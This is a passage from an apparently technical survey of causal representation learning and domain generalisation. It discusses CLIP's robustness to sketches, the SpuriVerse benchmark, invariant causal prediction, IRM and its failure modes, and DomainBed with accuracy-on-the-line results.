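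The earlier theorems also assume that the agent knows which domain or task it faces. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, so the agent has to infer the domain from experience. They prove that its memory must distinguish two domains if near-optimal behaviour passes through the same state in both but requires different actions there. If one action works well in both, the agent doesn't need to tell them apart.

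Nayebi concludes that, in general, good performance guarantees only the internal structure that the tasks test. If so, the amount of causal structure in a pretrained model should depend on which distribution shifts its training included.

### Sketches and the training data of CLIP

CLIP is a natural test case because it was trained on hundreds of millions of web images and does well on data that older models handle badly. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard dataset of about 1.3 million labelled images, usually do badly on sketches of the same objects, whereas CLIP recognises many of them. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues traced this robustness mainly to the make-up of CLIP's training data. The diversity of that data may have taught CLIP features that carry over to new kinds of image, or its training images may simply have included many sketches.

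Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second explanation by removing training images. They started with about 200 million captioned web images plus ImageNet. For each test sketch, they deleted every web image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet image was, removing 8.3 million images in total. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.78% on the sketches, compared with 50.21% before the deletion. A model trained only on ImageNet would be expected to score about 14%, because accuracy on shifted images tends to rise closely with accuracy on familiar ones. They concluded that close matches in the training data were not the main reason for CLIP's robustness.

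But deleting the closest matches to a sketch of a dog leaves many sketches of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, that at least 6.4% of the images in the most heavily pruned collection were still "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and built a training set of 57 million photographs. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photographs with renditions. The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models trained on equally large sets.

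| Training set (57 million images) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million photographs swapped for renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of web images | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Replacing some training photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. On most rendition tests, training on photographs alone gave about 0.4 times the accuracy of training on the same number of random web images. This ratio stayed much the same as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

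The measurements in the two papers are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 one. CLIP seems to need examples of a style, but not a near-copy of each object in that style. It may be able to combine what it learned about sketches from some objects with what it learned about dogs from photographs, which would mean that it learns about content and style separately to a limited degree. The 2023 experiment can't confirm this, because less similar sketches of dogs may have stayed in the training set. Training on photographs alone did help, giving an accuracy of 17.81%, well above chance, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Still, most of CLIP's advantage on renditions comes from training on renditions, so the diversity of its training data helped largely because the data covered the test domain.

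### Misleading cues after broad training

SpuriVerse, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues that includes the umbrella in sunshine, shows that the most broadly trained models from 2025 and earlier still relied on misleading cues. This suggests that broad training alone does not produce causal structure, because models that had learned it should have stopped relying on such cues.

Yang and colleagues began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, of which GPT-4o answered 11,225 wrongly. GPT-4o then flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly caused by a misleading cue, and human reviewers accepted 194. For each of these, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, keeping the question and the correct answer the same. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models lost 30 points or more when the cue was present. Most involved either an eye-catching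 object that drew attention away from the relevant one (37.1%) or objects that usually appear together (33.1%).

This last step deliberately changes the cue, which makes SpuriVerse better evidence about cues than a plain collection of errors. The step also favours cases that mislead the three models used for selection, so results from other models are more informative. OpenAI's o3, which was not used for selection, scored 50.00% on the generated images with cues and 85.48% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Random guessing would score 40.7%. Across all 15 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 30 to 50 points, though some of it may reflect harder questions or odd-looking generated images.

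These scores do not show how well the best models of late 2026 would do. In 2026, Bersch and colleagues tested existing vision models on objects against unrelated backgrounds, and the results suggest that models still depended on context. But these tests also left out the newest general-purpose systems.

### Telling structure from coverage

A model may score well on a new test set because it learned how the data arise, or because its training data included similar cases. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if they know what was in the training data, or if they change something that no training data could have covered.

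Researchers could train a model on photographs of a set of objects and sketches of only some of them, with no sketches of dogs, and then test it on sketches of dogs. If the model represents style and content separately, it should do nearly as well on these as on sketches of objects that were sketched in its training data. If coverage explains its performance, accuracy should instead depend on how similar the nearest training images are. The two CLIP studies are close to this design, but one left some matching sketches in the training data and the other removed the whole style.

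Changing a mechanism is a stricter test than changing the layout. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) includes both kinds of change in simulated worlds. It trains models only on the default environments, then tests them on seven altered ones. Some of the changes affect only the layout, for instance by making the agents travel further. Another changes how a cue relates to the world's behaviour, so a model that had learned the cue instead of the mechanism should fail there even if it copes with a new layout.

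Richens and Everitt's proof suggests a third approach, which is to announce the shift and see whether the model's decisions change at the right point. Yang and colleagues ran a rough version when they warned models that images might contain misleading features and asked them to describe these before answering. On the generated images with cues, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42.90% to 58.06%, while on ordinary questions it fell slightly, from 80.48% to 78.55%. So the model could partly discount a cue when warned, but it remained far less accurate when one was present. (Researchers can also look for causal variables inside a model, though finding one does not show that the model uses it under new shifts.)

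Yang and colleagues tested whether filling one gap in the training data also improves performance elsewhere. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated images for some cues, and its accuracy on questions about other cues rose from 35.20% to 78.40%. They suggest that the model learned a general skill of looking past a dominant cue and attending to the whole scene. But the cue pointed to a wrong answer in every fine-tuning example, so the model could also have learned to avoid the obvious choice. Its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%, as one would expect if it had begun to ignore cues even where they were reliable. A model that had learned when each cue was reliable would have improved on the misleading questions without losing accuracy on the ordinary ones.

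## Can causal structure be learned from the data available?

The case for causal predictors assumes someone knows which inputs are causes. Usually nobody does, so a model has to learn this from data, and the four views differ on whether it can.

### Testing every set of features

As long as nothing acts on the target directly, its relation to its direct causes is the same in every domain. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this fact into a search for causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

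1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, fit a regression that predicts the target, and test whether its coefficients and the spread of its errors are the same in all domains. Discard the set if they differ.
3. Report the features that appear in every surviving set.

For example, suppose we have records from two hospitals for the lung model $R \to Y \to S$, where $R$ is smoking, $Y$ is lung damage and $S$ is cough. The variance of smoking is 1 among the first hospital's patients and 4 among the second's.

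| Features | Best prediction and error, hospital 1 | Best prediction and error, hospital 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average damage, 2.00 | Average damage, 5.00 | Discard |
| Smoking | $R$, 1.00 | $R$, 1.00 | Keep |
| Cough | $0.67S$, 0.67 | $0.83S$, 0.83 | Discard |
| Smoking and cough | $(R+S)/2$, 0.50 | $(R+S)/2$, 0.50 | Keep |

Smoking is in both surviving sets and the cough is in only one, so the method correctly reports smoking.

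If each test wrongly discards an invariant set at most 5% of the time, then with a probability of at least 95%, every feature the method reports is a direct cause. This is because the true set of causes is on the list, so it is kept with a probability of at least 95%, and when it is kept, step 3 cannot report anything outside it. The guarantee doesn't require knowing which variables differ between the domains, as long as the target's own equation stays fixed.

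Because of this caution, the method often reports no features. Suppose the two hospitals differ only in how much cough medicine they give. Lung damage then has the same distribution in both, so the empty set survives and the surviving sets have no feature in common. This always happens when there is only one domain. It can also happen with near-duplicate features, such as "years smoked" and "packs smoked", if each passes the test alone. If a hidden confounder affects the target, or the domains change the target's equation, the tests may discard every set.

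Adding domains can increase the number of causes that can be identified from the data, and never reduces it. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method can find all the direct causes if, for each feature, some domain contains an intervention that shifts the average of that feature alone. In some causal graphs, a single intervention on the right cause is enough. Interventions on effects are less useful because they only rule out those effects as causes.

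The number of sets of features doubles with every extra feature. The diabetes table Nastl and Hardt used has 25 features and therefore about 33.5 million sets, although a preliminary screening step can reduce this number.

### Invariant risk minimisation

A photograph has no named columns to test. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore proposed learning the features and testing their invariance at the same time. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation $\Phi$ for which one classifier $w$ is the best choice in every training domain:

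$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi),\qquad w\in\bigcap_{e}B^e(\Phi)$$

$R^e$ is the average loss in domain $e$, and $w\circ\Phi$ means applying $w$ to the output of $\Phi$. $B^e(\Phi)$ is the set of classifiers that have the lowest loss in domain $e$ when applied to $\Phi$, and the constraint is that $w$ belongs to this set for every training domain. To illustrate the constraint, suppose we train a separate classifier on top of $\Phi$ in each country. If $\Phi$ includes the amount of grass in a photograph, the best weight on grass will depend on how often that country's cows stand on grass, so the classifiers will differ. They can all be the same if $\Phi$ includes only the animal's shape.

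This problem is hard to solve, because checking one representation means training a classifier to its optimum in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a number that multiplies it. The derivative is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that domain. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

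We can calculate the penalty for the earlier example with one cause $X_1$ and one effect $X_2$, where the noise in the effect has variance $v$. If the loss is half the squared error, the derivative is $\mathbb{E}[(\Phi-Y)\Phi]$. For the cause-only predictor, it is zero in every domain. For the predictor with equal weights, it is $0.25v-0.25$, which is zero at $v=1$ and 0.5 at $v=3$. A second training domain with a noisier effect is therefore enough to show that the equal-weights predictor is not invariant.

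### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, which they made from a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, flipped a random 25% of the labels, and then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain.

A model that uses only the digit can be right 75% of the time in any domain. One that uses only the colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. The average accuracies over ten runs were:

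| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM came within about six points of the model that had no colour information, although nothing in its training identified colour as the problem. The label noise matters because, without it, a model that classified the digits perfectly by shape would make no training errors, so also using colour would not improve its training accuracy.

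Part of IRM's success also came from information about the test domain. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings, including $\lambda$, using accuracy in both training and the test domain, but did not tune ERM this way. A user with no data from the new domain cannot choose settings like this, and in 2021 there was no principled alternative.

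### How many domains IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that in linear problems, invariance across enough sufficiently varied training domains implies invariance across all domains. The number of domains required grows with the number of input dimensions, which is very large for images. They hoped that two domains would often be enough, as in Colored MNIST, but had no theorem for the non-linear case.

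Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many training domains IRM needs in a simple classification model. In the model, some features depend on the label in the same way in every domain, while $d_e$ unstable features depend on it in a way that varies by domain. The inputs are a linear mixture of all these features. IRM finds the best invariant predictor only when it has more than $d_e$ training domains. With $d_e$ or fewer, some predictor that uses unstable features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss, so IRM selects it.

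This is because unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose a model measures grass and blue sky in photographs, each with independent noise of variance 1. Let $y=1$ if the photograph shows a cow and $y=-1$ if it doesn't. In the first country the averages for grass and sky are $2y$ and $y$, and in the second they are $y$ and $2y$. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum has an average of $3y$ and a variance of 2 in both countries, so IRM cannot distinguish it from a stable feature. Data from a third country, where both averages are $y$, would reveal the instability because the sum would average $2y$ there. With 100 unstable features, IRM would need data from more than 100 domains, and image benchmarks typically have only a handful.

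Rosenfeld and colleagues also studied non-linear mixtures, which are a better model of pixels. They constructed a predictor that ignores the unstable features on inputs close to the training data and uses them, as ERM would, on other inputs. With 500 unstable features, such a predictor can match the invariant one on all but about one in six million training examples, so its penalty is tiny. But in a domain far from all the training domains, it behaves almost exactly like ERM, and it is nearly always wrong if the unstable features have reversed strongly enough there.

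The proof shows that a bad predictor can score well on IRM's objective, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction depends on training domains that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Their own results are more favourable to exact invariance. If there are finitely many possible inputs, and the domains vary smoothly in a certain technical sense, almost any two domains are enough to identify the predictors that are invariant across all domains. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so a grouping will rarely look stable in both domains by chance. However, this result applies to IRM's original constraint, and people who use IRM almost always use the penalty instead.

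### A false invariance

Kamath and colleagues showed that the penalty can fail to exclude a predictor that is not invariant, however many domains there are. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, the digit $X_1$ and the colour $X_2$. The label and both inputs are each 1 or −1. The digit matches the label 90% of the time in every domain. The colour differs from the label with probability $\beta$, which is 0.2 in one training domain, 0.25 in the other, and 0.9 in the test domain.

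By symmetry, two numbers are enough to describe each predictor of interest. It outputs $aX_1$ when the digit and the colour agree, and $bX_1$ when they disagree, so it ignores colour only if $a=b$. The derivative in IRM's penalty is zero when

$$a^2(0.9-0.8\beta)+b^2(0.1+0.8\beta)=a(0.9-\beta)+b(\beta-0.1)$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so if they are equal at two values of $\beta$, they are equal at all values, and adding more domains of this kind changes nothing. Solving for two domains gives either $a=b$ or $a+b=1.25$. Setting $a=b$ yields the invariant predictor, with $a=b=0.8$, and one that always outputs zero. Setting $a+b=1.25$ yields a predictor with $a\approx0.96$ and $b\approx0.29$, and another with these values swapped. Both depend on colour, yet their penalty is zero in every domain.

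IRM chooses whichever of the four has the lowest training loss, which is the one with $a\approx0.96$. The losses are:

| Predictor | Training, $\beta=0.2$ | Training, $\beta=0.25$ | Test, $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Truly invariant | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRM does worse than ERM in the test domain. Its penalty misses errors in individual outputs because it tests only whether rescaling all the predictions together would reduce the loss. When the digit and colour disagree, the output of 0.29 is too low in both training domains, where the best values are 0.38 and 0.50. When they agree, the output of 0.96 is slightly too high. The two errors cancel in the derivative of the loss with respect to the scale.

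Neural networks trained on a matching version of Colored MNIST did not fail quite so badly. IRM lost its advantage over ERM, but the two had about the same loss in the test domain. Limited data cause another difficulty, because random variation makes the measured correlations differ slightly between domains, even for a stable feature. Kamath and colleagues simulated this variation by changing the probabilities of three domains by at most one percentage point. When they forced the derivative to be exactly zero, only the predictor that always outputs zero remained. IRM therefore has to tolerate small nonzero derivatives, with $\lambda$ large enough to discourage unstable features but small enough to leave some useful predictors.

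### What later variants repaired

V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between training domains, would avoid the mistake in this example because the truly invariant predictor has the same loss in both training domains, while the false one does not. But equal loss is the wrong requirement if one hospital has noisier records, because the causal predictor will then have a higher loss there. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extended their theorems to several of these alternatives to IRM, which need just as many domains.

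Other work made training more reliable. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, noticed that nearly all earlier studies had used all 50,000 Colored MNIST images in each training step, which can leave a model stuck in a poor solution. They switched to batches of about 1,000 images and tested each model at 19 strengths of the colour link instead of one. The original IRM penalty improved from 67.1% to 68.3% on average, and the gap between its best and worst settings shrank from 3.4 to 2.0 points. Seven variants, including the original, scored between 67.7% and 68.8%. ERM averaged 49.2%, with a gap of about 91 points.

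By 2023, researchers could reliably make a network mostly ignore colour in this task, and the choice of variant made little difference. These networks still scored about five points below the model trained on grey images (73.4%). Colored MNIST is also unusually favourable, because it has one unstable feature, whose strength differs between its two domains. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, only two of the eight IRM methods that Zhang and colleagues tried beat ERM, both by less than 0.4 points.

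### Hidden variables

IRM is designed to find a representation that predicts one target. Causal representation learning often has the more ambitious aim of recovering all the hidden variables behind the data. The first obstacle to this recovery is that very different sets of variables can explain the same data equally well.

Suppose two hidden variables $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, with normal distributions of mean 0 and variance 1, and the inputs are a linear mixture of them. Now define

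$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The new variables are also independent and normal with variance 1, and a different linear mixture of them produces exactly the same inputs, so no amount of unlabelled data is enough to tell which pair is real. For example, if $z_1$ is the brightness of the light and $z_2$ is the size of the object, $z_1'$ is a meaningless blend of the two.

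The problem goes away for linear mixtures if at most one of the variables is normally distributed, but Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that it remains for non-linear ones. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result about disentangled representations, in which each internal variable is supposed to correspond to one factor in the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. Independence is also a doubtful assumption for finding causal variables, since causes and their effects are usually correlated.

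Data from several domains can settle the question. Suppose that in a second domain the variance of $z_1$ rises to 4 and nothing else changes. The true variables are still independent there, but $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ now have a covariance of 1.5, so we can rule them out. More generally, let the inputs be $x=Az$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, and let the diagonal matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$ contain the variances of the hidden variables in the two domains. The covariance matrices of the inputs are $\Sigma_1=AD_1A^\top$ and $\Sigma_2=AD_2A^\top$, so

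$$\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{-1}=A\,D_2D_1^{-1}A^{-1}$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of $A$, up to their scale and order, as long as every variance changes by a different factor. If all the variances double, the second domain adds no information about $A$.

Paired views, such as two pictures of the same object with different lighting and colours, provide a different kind of information. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2021 that a model can separate the shared content from the style by learning a representation that is the same for both pictures and otherwise keeps as much information as possible. Their proof assumes that the relation between the hidden variables and the picture is smooth and invertible, and that every part of the style changes in some of the pairs. The model recovers the content as a block, so it may still mix shape and size together. The choice of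 pairs determines what counts as content, so if the background never differs within a pair, it counts as content too.

### One intervention for each variable

Interventions can identify hidden variables that cause one another. In 2023 Chandler Squires and colleagues proved this for linear models. Their theorem assumes that:

- each hidden variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus independent noise;
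- the inputs are a linear mixture of the hidden variables, from which one could recover them if one knew the mixture;
- there is one dataset without interventions, and one for each hidden variable in which an intervention cuts that variable off from its causes and changes its noise.

These data determine the hidden variables and the causal graph between them, except for the variables' names and scales. The learner does not need to know which intervention affected which variable. If even one variable lacks an intervention, two different causal models can fit all the data.

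The proof relies on each intervention changing only one equation. If an intervention acts on a variable with no causes, the inverse covariance matrix of the inputs changes along a single direction, and that direction gives the formula for computing the variable from the inputs. Once we know the variables without causes, we can work down through the graph.

The assumptions are hard to meet. Researchers in a laboratory can sometimes intervene on one variable at a time, for example by switching off single genes. But photographs from different countries differ in many ways at once, and nobody can say which hidden variables changed or whether the list of changes is complete.

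Other theorems use different combinations of domains, paired views and interventions. In 2024 Dingling Yao and colleagues showed that many of them have the same basic form. They assume that some property of the hidden variables stays the same across certain groups of data, and the learning method searches for a representation with that property. In paired pictures, for instance, the property is the content, while in data from several domains it might be the distribution of one variable. This shared form lets researchers combine assumptions that used to belong to separate methods. It also means that the invariance that identifies a variable need not be causal. Two pictures share content because of how someone paired them, and concluding that the content causes a label requires a further assumption.

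### Choosing between causal structures

A practical consequence is that a method can enforce the wrong invariance. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to let the data choose between three conditions, each of which suits a different causal structure:

| Causal structure | What the representation must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The target causes the inputs | Among cases with the same target, it has the same distribution in every domain |
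| The inputs cause the target, and a hidden variable affects the inputs | Among cases with the same representation, the target has the same distribution in every domain (a stronger form of IRM's condition) |
| A hidden variable affects both the target and some of the inputs | It has the same distribution in every domain |

Imposing the wrong condition on a representation can remove useful information. If a disease is more common on a specialist ward than in general practice, any good predictor of it will give higher values on average on the ward. A predictor can't do this if its only input is a representation that has the same distribution in both places.

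Their method measures how far the current representation violates each condition. If the violations are $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$, condition $k$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_k=\frac{e^{-\beta V_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta V_j}}$$

so training puts most pressure on the condition that the representation already comes closest to satisfying. The number $\beta$, which has nothing to do with the colour probability above, grows during training and makes the choice firmer. The reasoning is that a representation can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, whereas satisfying a wrong one costs accuracy.

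On simulated data from the three structures, the method picked the right one in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 samples. On five harder tests, which Behnam and Wang built from published causal networks, it was right in 75% to 95% of runs. Its choice was unstable with only two training domains. These results show that the method can use the data to tell three given structures apart when one of them is correct, which is much easier than finding an unknown causal graph.

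The results on Colored MNIST are weak evidence for the method. It scored 45.2% in the test domain, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM, but guessing would score about 50%. Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty weight using accuracy in the test domain. They report that the method identified the correct structure, in which the target causes the inputs, in 92% of runs. But this dataset cannot show which structure is correct, because the mix of digits and the rate of label noise are the same in every domain. A representation of the digit alone therefore satisfies all three conditions.

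On PACS, the method selected different structures depending on which three of the four styles it trained on. A statistical test rejected even the best-fitting condition every time, so Behnam and Wang describe the selected structure as only the closest of the three candidate structures.

### Tests with known causes

In most real datasets nobody knows the true hidden variables, so researchers cannot check whether a method has found them. In 2025 Juan Gamella and colleagues avoided this problem by using a light tunnel, a laboratory device like the one Kühne and colleagues used. They set the colour of a lamp and the angles of two polarising filters, and photographed the result. They then tested whether methods representing several different approaches could recover the settings from the images. They had built the experiment to satisfy the core assumptions of causal representation learning.

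None of the methods recovered the true causes. Gamella and colleagues then tested them on simpler synthetic data instead of real images. Most still failed, so the complexity of real images cannot fully explain the failures. The real data also violated some methods' assumptions about how the causes produce the image. These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the methods, because photographs of the outside world have far more hidden variables and no experimenter to control them. They do not refute the identifiability theorems, which are about ideal learners with unlimited data.

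Other experiments have tested whether having the right variables is enough for a model to generalise to new combinations of them. In 2021 Milton Montero and colleagues trained models on sets of simple images that left out certain combinations of factors, such as squares on the right-hand side of the picture. The training images included squares elsewhere and other shapes on the right. The models were mostly unable to reconstruct the missing combinations, however well their representations separated the factors. They did no better when given the true factors as inputs, because the network that turns the factors into an image had learned only the combinations in its training data.

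In 2022 Lukas Schott and colleagues extended this kind of test to more than 2,000 models, trained with 17 approaches, including some with full supervision. The models had to name the factors in an image instead of drawing it. All the approaches had difficulty when a factor took values outside its training range, but when only one factor did so, the models could still name the others fairly well. This is a modest version of what the causal argument predicts, since a change in one factor left most of the model's other answers intact. It appeared even in models not trained to separate the factors.

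## Images: do the standard tests contain the shifts that matter?

Much of the evidence on invariance methods comes from image classification, where datasets often record each picture's source and so are already divided into domains. An image test can support or undermine the causal argument only if the new domain breaks a correlation that ordinary training relies on. Researchers disagree about how many of the standard tests meet this condition.

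### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for generalising to new image domains, but had tested them on different datasets and under different rules. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gave ERM and eight specialised methods the same test, and none of the eight clearly beat ERM.

Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven datasets. Two contain handwritten digits, rotated in one and coloured in the other, and five contain pictures of objects or animals. In PACS, the domains are four picture styles. Terra Incognita uses Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, and its domains are four camera locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They tried 20 random settings of each method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks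 in total.

A method's score depends on which of the 20 settings counts as its result. They compared three rules for choosing it:

1. Take the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
2. Leave out each training domain in turn, and take the setting that does best on average on the missing domain.
3. Take the setting with the highest accuracy on images from the test domain. They call this an "oracle" and do not regard it as a valid test, because a real user has no such images.

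The average accuracies over the seven datasets, in per cent, were:

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| Left-out training domain | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.7 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

Under every rule, the best method was less than one point ahead of ERM. Their version of ERM also beat the best published result on all four datasets where they compared the two (on PACS, by 85.7% to 84.5%). They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and stronger data augmentation (random crops, colour changes and similar edits to the training images). Some of the gains that earlier papers credited to special methods may therefore have come from weak baselines. A specialised method had a large advantage only on Colored MNIST, and the size of that advantage depended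 on the selection rule. Under the oracle rule, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Under the second rule, a method called MMD scored 42.6% and ERM 34.2%, both worse than guessing. Under the first rule, every method scored about 52%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had doubts about the datasets. In six of the seven, all but Colored MNIST, a new domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to their labels. They also asked why anyone should expect a network that has seen only photographs to recognise cartoons, when a user could collect and label a few cartoons. *OoD-Bench* (2022) similarly notes that most work had used datasets dominated by diversity shift (new styles and surroundings), and that Colored MNIST drew attention to correlation shift.

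The comparison has changed little since 2020. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) reports that ERM often has the highest accuracy in new domains on popular benchmarks. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) broke the specialised methods' errors into parts. They found that on Colored MNIST most methods made their representations invariant only across the training domains, and that on tissue images from several hospitals, enforcing invariance made the representation worse for a new hospital. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) criticises DomainBed's rules, and proposes testing on several hidden domains at once and replacing the usual pretraining on labelled images.

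### Accuracy on the line

ERM's good results fit a broader pattern. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each one on familiar and on shifted data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models usually lay close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on shifted data}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar data}) + b$$

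The function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On a line with $a=1$ and $b=-1$, a model with 97.7% accuracy on familiar data would get 84.1% on shifted data, and would still be more accurate than a model that fell from 84.1% to 50%.

For 219 ImageNet models on a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. For 162 models on satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. For photos of animals at new camera locations, it explained 88% for pretrained models and 54% for models trained from scratch. The fit broke down on Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection in tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one.

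Some researchers took the line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare. If a cue helped in training but hurt elsewhere, the models that relied on it most should be the most accurate on familiar data and the least accurate on new data, so the line should slope downwards. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) quotes a large study by Florian Wenzel and colleagues that "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness". This view implies that the best way to prepare a model for a new domain is to maximise its accuracy on the old one.

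### When a test can expose a shortcut

A small model shows when the line should slope downwards. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. A core feature $x_1$, such as the shape of an animal, has an average of $y$ in every domain. A cue $x_2$, such as the background, has an average of $my$, with $m=1$ in training. Both have independent normal noise with variance 1. A classifier adds them up as $x_1+wx_2$ and answers with the sign of the total, which has an average of $(1+wm)y$ and a variance of $1+w^2$. Its accuracy is therefore

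$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+wm}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right)$$

| Weight on the cue, $w$ | Training domain ($m=1$) | Cue at half strength ($m=0.5$) | Cue useless ($m=0$) | Cue reversed ($m=-0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 63.8% |

Both classifiers that use the cue still beat the shape-only classifier when the cue is at half strength. A model that relies on this shortcut would therefore score higher on a test with this shift than a model that had learned only the shape. The classifier with $w=1$ falls behind the shape-only classifier once the cue has lost about 59% of its strength.

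Salaudeen and Koyejo, with colleagues, derive general conditions of this kind. Their earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, summarises the idea: in the new domain, the non-causal correlation must reverse, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. In the 2025 paper, also presented at ICLR 2026, they prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a test meets their conditions. Most of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of shifts taken from real applications, still showed the line, so they call those datasets misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. They suggest building new tests around outside events that changed the data, such as a pandemic. According to Stanford HAI, the paper also advises against averaging results across datasets, since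 an average can hide the few that matter.

The argument weakens the claim that DomainBed refuted causal methods, because a method that removes harmful correlations has no advantage on a test without them. But whether a test is misspecified depends on its purpose. A hospital that expects only mild shifts should test on mild shifts, and ERM's high score on such a test is good evidence for using ERM there. Choosing only tests where higher in-distribution accuracy doesn't go with higher out-of-distribution accuracy would also favour causal methods, unless someone can show that such shifts are common in practice.

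A straight rising line does not prove that a test is harmless, either. Suppose every model gives the cue a weight of 0.5, the cue reverses to $m=-0.5$, and the models differ only in how strong a signal $k$ they extract from the animal's shape. The probit of accuracy is $(k+0.5)/1.12$ in training and $(k-0.25)/1.12$ in the new domain. The difference is 0.67 for every model, so the models lie on a line with a slope of 1, yet each would do better in the new domain if it ignored the cue. The line slopes downwards only if the models differ enough in how much they use the cue, which depends on which models researchers choose to train.

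### Which models researchers compare

Teney and colleagues found that this choice had hidden downward slopes in real data. They took ten networks that the makers of Camelyon17 had trained and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate at the training hospitals were less accurate at the new one. The differences in accuracy at the training hospitals were small, so to cover a wider range they trained 24 last layers at a time, with a penalty for relying on the same features. Accuracy at the new hospital then rose with accuracy at the training hospitals up to a point, and fell beyond it.

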